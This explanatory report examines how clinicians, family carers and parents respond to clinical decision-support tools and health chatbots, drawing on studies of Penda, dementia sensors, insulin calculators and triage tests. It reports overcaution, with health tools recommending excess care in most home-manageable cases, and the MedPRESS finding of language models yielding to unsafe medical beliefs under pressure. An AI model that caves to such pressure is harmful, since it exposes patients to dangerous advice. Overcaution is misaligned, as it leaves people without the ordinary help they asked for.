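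From March 2025, Penda worked to change this. Managers and experienced colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, and clinicians received weekly coaching. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers, and praised those who did well. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in red, with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
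| Visits that ended in red, in shadow mode | 35–40% | 40% |
| Visits with a red first response, with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| Visits with a red first response, in shadow mode | 45–50% | 45–50% |

Over time, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red responses, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some problems before the model flagged them. They also seem to have resolved more of the warnings they got. At the start, roughly eight visits ended in red for every ten that began in red, and at the end fewer than six did. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a visit can begin without a red response and get one later.

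Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Penda's engineers also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, so more clinicians probably saw the warnings in time to act on them.

### Better care or better scores

Care seems to have improved along with the scores, which supports the use of coaching. In the first month, independent doctors found 4% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the coaching began, they found 13% fewer. The difference in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%.

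The colours also broadly matched the doctors' ratings. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, 54% where it was left in yellow and 34% where it was left in green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%, but for the choice of tests, the error rate did not clearly differ by colour.

If clinicians had been leaving warnings in red mainly because they hadn't seen or read them, coaching would have removed uninformative refusals and made the remaining ones more meaningful. Reviewers in the later randomized trial judged only 8% of outright refusals justified, which gives some support to the idea that clinicians seldom had good reasons to refuse.

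But some visits should end in red. The doctors who rated them found no meaningful error in 54% of the diagnoses and 32% of the treatments that were left red. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. The injection was probably the right choice, and keeping it would have worsened the clinician's score.

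A clinician in this position can improve his score by changing the treatment or by rewording his notes until the warning goes away. The model's only input is the record, so a fuller description can clear the warning just as better treatment can. Clinicians with the tool did write longer notes, with a median of 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. Fuller notes are useful in themselves, but the doctors who rated the care also saw only the records, so some of the apparent fall in errors may be due to better documentation.

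Korom and colleagues raise the related concern that clinicians who had been getting feedback from a language model may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Two language models' ratings of the visits showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

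Ranking clinicians by tenths creates another problem, because someone is always in the bottom tenth, even if everyone is responding well. A perfect score isn't necessarily good either. By the end of the study, clinicians at the 10th percentile left no visits in red. Reviewers in the later trial judged about 4% of red warnings unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who clears 100 of them has probably followed some bad advice. The clinicians with the highest rates of visits left in red got worse again near the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that they had disengaged. If so, many of the remaining refusals may have been the least thoughtful ones.

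Coaching was a reasonable response to good warnings that clinicians were missing. But once a refusal lowers a clinician's score, the left-in-red rate becomes a poor guide to whether the advice is right. Penda already had a thumbs-down button for clinicians who disagreed. Clinicians rated 12.5% of the model's responses, and 5.5% of those ratings were negative. It would be better to leave a warning out of a clinician's score if she marks it as wrong, and have someone check a sample of these cases so that clinicians don't use the button just to avoid a bad score.

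### Checks a hospital can run

Response times are the easiest thing to check. Reading 50 words takes most people about 12 seconds, so someone who closes a 50-word alert in one second hasn't read it that time. But Newton and colleagues point out that a fast response may come from someone who recognizes the alert, and a slow one from someone who finds it confusing. Comparing the same person's response times across alerts is more useful. Someone who closes a rare, dangerous alert as quickly as one she sees every day is probably responding by habit.

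Large differences between staff who see similar patients can also reveal a problem, but they don't show which staff are right. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, even after adjustment for patient complexity. The nurse practitioners may have found the alerts more useful because they had less training in pharmacology, or they may have deferred to the software more readily. Comparing staff would also miss a habit they all share, such as every nurse on a ward overriding 90% of all recommendations.

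Reviewing a sample of charts can show whether people are overriding relevant alerts. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* (2024) describes a trial in 38 clinics where primary care clinicians overrode or dismissed 83% of 2,677 alerts and acted on 11%. When researchers reviewed 1,355 patients' records, they confirmed a primary headache disorder, such as migraine, in 54%. Clinicians probably dismissed many alerts about patients who had such a disorder. But a chart may not show that the patient had come about something more urgent, and the alert had no benefit for patients' headaches in the trial.

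Mistakes by reviewers can also make informative overrides look uninformative. Suppose reviewers misjudge one in five of the recommendations given to the careful nurse, both right and wrong ones. She would then appear to override 60% of wrong advice and 34% of right advice, instead of 90% and 30%. Such mistakes are a realistic concern, since pairs of doctors who rated the same visits at Penda agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

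A hospital can test people directly by giving them simulated wrong advice in practice cases, where no patient is at risk. The test must also include correct advice, because a nurse who overrides 90% of all advice will catch as many planted errors as a careful nurse. With only ten planted errors, a difference of two or three between nurses could easily be luck. People who know they are being tested may also take more care, so a good result shows that they can recognize wrong advice, but not that they do so on an ordinary night shift.

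Comparing staff who see the advice with staff for whom it runs in shadow mode shows whether the advice changes decisions. At Penda, this comparison showed that the warnings initially had little effect. The comparison can miss changes that cancel out, such as when some clinicians adopt good advice and others adopt bad advice. The advice can also influence staff who don't see it. Penda's two groups worked in the same clinics, and one clinician said that better notes by colleagues with the tool had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

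Staff who accepted everything would produce the largest difference from shadow mode, so a difference also doesn't show good judgement. To check for that, the hospital can have reviewers judge whether a sample of the advice from both groups was right, without knowing which group it came from. If seeing the advice changes decisions much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, the staff are telling right advice from wrong.

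## Family members and other carers at home

A hospital can check how its nurses respond to recommendations by reviewing charts and comparing nurses with one another. Nobody does this for a daughter who looks after her father at home. She may be the only person who sees a recommendation, and if she ignores it, the company that makes the software may never find out.

A daughter caring for her father at home knows things about him that no record contains, such as how he looks when he is falling ill. But she may lack the training to judge a dose or recognize an unusual symptom, and she has no colleague to ask in the middle of the night. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* found that people without medical training often seek care they don't need, yet tend to miss emergencies. So she may readily notice when software is wrong about her father's habits but often fail to notice when it has missed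 something dangerous.

### Sensors in the homes of people with dementia

*The evaluation of a decision support system integrating assistive technology* (2024) describes a small field test of the dementia dashboard described at the start of this report. The test involved 41 older people with dementia or cognitive impairment in the Netherlands, Italy and Taiwan, each with one family carer and one professional. They tried devices such as motion sensors, a mattress that tracks sleep, a GPS tracker and a medicine dispenser.

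Carers noticed errors that only someone who knew the home could explain. When a visiting care worker opened the fridge, the system recorded that the person with dementia had opened it. One man's bed was in his living room, and when visitors sat on it, the mattress data suggested that he was in bed. A family carer pointed out that the dispenser could show that someone had removed the tablets, but not that he had swallowed them.

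Carers could switch the monitoring off during visits, but they mostly left it on, so the false data stayed. Dutch professionals asked for a button to confirm or discard an event. The dashboard showed only fictional data during the study, so corrections could not have improved it. Italian professionals still considered the data accurate, which suggests that people can trust a clear display before anyone has tested it. The researchers listed design improvements for the next version.

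A discard button would need to prompt the user for a reason. A daughter might discard an event because the cleaner caused it, in which case the system needs a way to tell people apart. She might also discard it because the sensor was badly placed and needs moving, or because the event was real but unimportant, which calls for a higher alert threshold.

Carers had more influence on the dashboard before anyone used it. Lukkien and colleagues report that people who helped design it asked for control, transparency and accuracy, and the developers turned their requests and sketches into a working mock-up. But family carers and people with dementia took part only in the first of the four stages, and the later stages relied on professionals, managers and technical staff. This made sense for a product aimed first at professionals, but the project team expects family carers to use it eventually.

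### A simulated task checker

Software that reminds someone to brush her teeth usually can't tell her son whether she did. *From Checking to Sensemaking* (Lai, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "caregiver-in-the-loop" system to fill this gap. After a reminder, a language model would ask a follow-up question, judge how worrying the answer was and flag it for the carer if necessary. The carer could reword the questions and decide what should trigger an alert.

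The system exists only as a simulation. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions for 64 reminders from earlier home studies, once with background information from carers and once without, and also invented the answers. Two experienced carers who advised the project helped design a step in which a carer rewrites a question. The new version goes into the prompt as an example for later questions, so corrections could change the system, at least in the simulation.

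The background information made some questions more sensible. Without it, GPT-4 generated a question about whether the person had checked the schedule for a "Home and Garden show" reminder. With it, the question was whether she was watching the show on TV. But the researcher who built the prototype also scored the questions, and no person with dementia answered any of them.

Lai and colleagues then showed examples to ten family carers and one person with dementia. Carers said that people with dementia often answer "yes" automatically, so they preferred asking "Is your toothbrush wet?" to "Did you brush your teeth?" They were used to looking for physical evidence. One had doubted a relative's report of two baths because there were no towels to wash.

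They also wanted to adjust the alert threshold as the dementia progressed. A family could then stop alerts about unwatered plants, for example, but no committee would review the change. A son who turned off alerts about missed lunches in a good month might forget to turn them back on when his mother began losing weight. The software could prompt him every few months to check whether the setting still suited her.

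Some carers were content to rely on the AI, while others felt its mistakes would still be their responsibility. "It's you that takes on the worries of the world," one said. Carers named medication as their top priority. The researchers excluded medication reminders from the simulation on ethical grounds, so the study gives no evidence about the task carers most wanted to check.

Other software is meant to help the carers themselves. Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, had 16 carers of people with dementia try Carey, a chatbot built on GPT-4o, in eight scenarios such as burnout and a lack of support. The carers liked getting immediate answers without judgement, but worried about whether they could trust the information and about relying on the chatbot emotionally. They could reply to Carey during a conversation, but the researchers used their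 comments to develop design recommendations, not to revise the chatbot.

### Changing a child's insulin dose

Parents of children with type 1 diabetes have more control, because they can change both the recommended dose and the settings used to calculate it. These children need insulin with meals, and many families use a dose calculator in a pump or an app. According to *Carbohydrate Counting in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes*, the calculator bases the dose on the carbohydrate in the meal, the child's glucose before the meal and the insulin still active from earlier doses.

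Suppose a girl is about to eat 45 grams of carbohydrate. Her settings are one unit of insulin for every 15 grams and an expected drop in glucose of 5 mmol/L per unit. Her glucose is 11 mmol/L, her target is 6, and half a unit from an earlier dose is still active.

- For the food: 45 ÷ 15 = 3 units
- To bring her glucose down: (11 − 6) ÷ 5 = 1 unit
- Minus the insulin still active: 0.5 units
- Suggested dose: 3.5 units

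Her father knows she has football after lunch, and exercise lowers glucose, so he changes the dose to 2.5 units. This override is not a reason to change her settings.

Repeated overrides in the same direction may mean that a setting is wrong. Suppose a girl with diabetes has on-target glucose before breakfast and her insulin calculator suggests 3 units for 45 grams of carbohydrate, but her father gives 4 on most mornings. If her glucose is back on target by lunch, she probably needs one unit for about every 11 grams at breakfast (45 ÷ 4), and the family can change that setting with their clinic. If the larger dose often leaves her glucose too low, the calculator's suggestion was right. If her father sometimes raises the dose and sometimes lowers it, he is probably responding to sport, illness or unfinished meals, and no single setting would make those overrides unnecessary.

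This slow feedback loop can work without the developer because the family and the clinic can revise the settings themselves. They can also judge each override by the later glucose readings, whereas many hospital logs lack an outcome to judge overrides by.

### How often families change the dose

Children who have just started on an automated pump rarely get a dose that differs from the one it suggests. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) followed children for three months on the Omnipod 5, which adjusts insulin automatically between meals. The median override rate was 4% for children under six, 2% for those aged 6 to 11, and 3% for those aged 12 to 17, or roughly three to six overrides a month at about five doses a day. But in the youngest and oldest groups, a quarter of the children had rates of about 19% or more. The medians may be low because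 the suggestions were good, or because newly trained parents did not yet feel able to question them.

Studies of people with type 1 diabetes more generally have found higher rates. In *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, users of a diabetes app accepted 569 of 842 suggested doses, reduced 101 and increased 172. Their glucose afterwards was no different whether they had accepted the suggestion or changed it. That comparison can't show whether the changes helped, because people may have changed the dose only when the suggestion was wrong for that meal. The same limitation applied to the nurses' insulin doses described earlier.

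Giving the calculator more information does not necessarily reduce overrides. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* tested one that automatically accounted for whether glucose was rising or falling. The 25 users took a median of 91% of doses exactly as recommended, compared with 89% with a standard calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Parents may prefer to tell the system what they know instead of overruling it. In *Reduced burden of diabetes and improved quality of life*, parents of 20 children aged one to seven tried an automated insulin system at home. Ninety percent of those who responded worried less about their child's glucose, but parents wanted more ways to give the system information, such as setting a temporary glucose target. If a father could enter his daughter's football match, the pump could give less insulin all afternoon, and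 the record would show why the dose was lower.

### When the settings are not the problem

Settings that suited a child at diagnosis can become outdated as she grows. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) examined up to four years of data from young people using automated systems. Doses for carbohydrate fell from 58% of their daily insulin to 34%, while doses given for other reasons rose from 0.3 to 3.3 units a day. The young people also spent less time in the target glucose range. Their carbohydrate settings may not have kept up with their needs. But they also went from 5.5 carbohydrate doses a day to 3.7, so some may have stopped entering all their meals, and a stronger setting would not help with meals that were not entered.

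Some overrides have little to do with the calculator. Lawrence, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Increased bolus overrides and lower time in range*, linked more frequent overrides and poorer glucose control to disordered eating in Australian adolescents. A clinic that treats every cluster of overrides as a settings problem could miss a teenager who needs a different kind of help. Some overrides also go unrecorded, because a parent who wants a larger dose can enter more carbohydrate than the child will eat and then accept the calculator's suggestion.

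Automated insulin delivery can make missed meal doses and poor pump settings less dangerous but harder to notice. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* reports that an automated system made up for missed or poorly judged meal doses in children. If the pump also makes up for a setting that delivers too little insulin, the child's glucose may look fine, so the clinic should check how much extra insulin the pump is giving.

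A family is also unlikely to find a fault in the software, because its effects might look to a parent like a few bad days. That trial suspended its pump software for about three months in 2019 because another study had found an error in it. Fifty of the children went back to pumps without automation for ten weeks.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot gives a carer no settings to adjust, and its advice depends heavily on what she tells it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use such advice. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

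| | Share that named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

The models lost some accuracy because participants left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. More accuracy was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers, so participants were barely able to pick out the right ones.

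People in the comparison group were more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most participants in every group chose wrongly. These models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the person noticed and how she judged the answer. The models scored better when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, so tests with simulated users can make a chatbot look safer than it is.

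A few participants corrected the chatbot by steering the conversation away from its mistakes, and one seems to have held back information to test its suggestions. But two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got advice to seek emergency care. Neither could see the other's answer, so they had no obvious reason to doubt their own.

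### A relative's reassuring remark

Carers also tell chatbots their own and other people's opinions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether such remarks change the advice from OpenAI's consumer health tool. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways. Half of the versions included a misleading remark that was either reassuring (such as "My friend said it's nothing serious") or alarming.

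The remarks had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable. There, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, a narrow majority that the paper's summary emphasizes. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. So irrelevant opinions did influence the tool, but the test doesn't show that a relative's dismissive remark often stopped it from sending someone to hospital.

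The same study's best-known result is that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. This figure comes from four written cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of those cases on six other models. With the original prompt, which made the models pick a letter and forbade questions, they underestimated the urgency of 17% of the emergencies. When they answered patient-style messages in free text, the figure was 50%, but every answer scored as too slow recommended care the same day.

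Across all the study's cases, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. A single-message test can't show what happens next. A carer who checks and reports back may get better advice than the score suggests, though Bean and colleagues' participants often left out important details.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same cases to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. The remarks had no detectable effect on its advice, although the results don't rule out a modest one. OpenEvidence underestimated 12.5% of emergencies and recommended too much care in 68% of the cases that people could have managed at home. ChatGPT Health's rate of overcaution was about the same, at 65%, so general overcaution doesn't explain why the remarks had less effect on OpenEvidence. All the remarks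 were misleading, so ignoring them was correct, and the test could not show whether OpenEvidence would respond properly to a relative who mentioned something important.

### Why a system should not give in too easily

A chatbot should change its advice when a carer's objection adds useful information, but if it gives way to every objection, it can't protect her when she is wrong. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 language models in 600 scripted conversations about unsafe beliefs, such as the belief that it is fine to take two products that both contain paracetamol. The scripted messages became more insistent each time, whatever the model replied.

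| What the message contained | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| The first question | 5.9% |
| The person's own experience | 58.5% |
| The views of friends and family | 39.0% |
| Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| A demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so a lack of medical knowledge did not cause most of the later failures. After the message about friends and family, 46% of the replies took no clear position, which makes the dip at that point less reassuring. Telling the models not to give in lowered unsafe agreement across whole conversations from about 58% to 44%. Most of the models were open-weight and many were small. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, at 22%. The scoring was strict, since a reply that included warnings but still supported the belief counted as unsafe.

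How much harm a system does by giving in to the user depends on how often the user is right. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgent a case was before and after using a symptom app. In 199 cases, either the person's first answer or the app's advice was right, but not both, and the app was right in 170 of them. If the app had given in every time, its advice would have become right in 29 cases and wrong in 170. Participants did not defer to the app too readily, keeping their right answer in 21 of the 29 cases where it was wrong, but they adopted its right answer in only 63 of the 170.

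Unlike those participants, a daughter caring for her father often knows things about him that the chatbot doesn't, though what she knows may be mixed with her opinion. If she says "He's always like this", it could be wishful thinking, or it could mean that his doctor examined him for the same breathlessness last week and found nothing new. The chatbot should ask what she means, and change its advice if she reports the examination but not if she only offers reassurance.

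Most tests don't separate objections that add information from those that only express disagreement. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that when a simulated patient reveals a case gradually, researchers can't tell whether a model changed its answer because of the patient's belief, new clinical information or simple disagreement. A better test would use pairs of conversations with the same objection, adding a relevant fact to only one. A good system would change its advice much more often when the fact is included.

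The carer can keep the final decision even if the software's advice doesn't change. If she overrides a warning, it stays on the screen for her to reconsider in an hour or show to her brother, unless the chatbot withdraws it when she objects.

### The cared-for person's own refusal

A carer may accept a recommendation, such as using a location tracker, that the person she cares for refuses. Someone with dementia may still be able to make some decisions. A woman who can no longer manage her money, for example, may still understand what a tracker does and not want one.

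In the dashboard study, people with dementia could choose devices with their carers and switch them later. They had to be able to consent, with help from their carers. But the Italian participants were at stages five to seven of a seven-stage dementia scale, so some may have understood little of what they were agreeing to. Participants in Italy and the Netherlands were less satisfied with the devices than their carers were. One complained of "too many wires, too many things in the house".

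They generally preferred devices that barely affected their daily lives, such as passive sensors. Such devices are also the hardest to refuse, because a person may forget they are there. Dutch carers assumed that most participants were unaware of the technology around them. Agreement on the first day is weak evidence of consent six months later if nobody has mentioned the sensors since.

The GPS tracker was easier to refuse, since a person could leave it at home. One participant thought he might not need it because he could still manage his usual walk. A professional suggested attaching it permanently to something the person always carries, such as keys or a belt. That would help someone who forgets the tracker, but it would also remove the simplest way to refuse it. A tracker left at home sends the same signal whether its owner forgot it or left it there on purpose.

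The simulated task checker has a similar gap. It sorts answers into low, medium and high concern, with no category for "I don't want to". If a woman skips her bath because she is tired, her son may get the same alert as if she had forgotten. The software should record her refusal separately from a missed task and from her son's decision to dismiss an alert. Otherwise a developer could treat her choice as a failed reminder and make the next reminder more insistent.

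Her refusal doesn't have to be final in every case. She can skip a bath or leave the plants unwatered, but leaving the stove on could harm her neighbours as well. While she can still decide, the family could ask her which risks she accepts and when they may use a tracker, and then set the alerts to match her answers.
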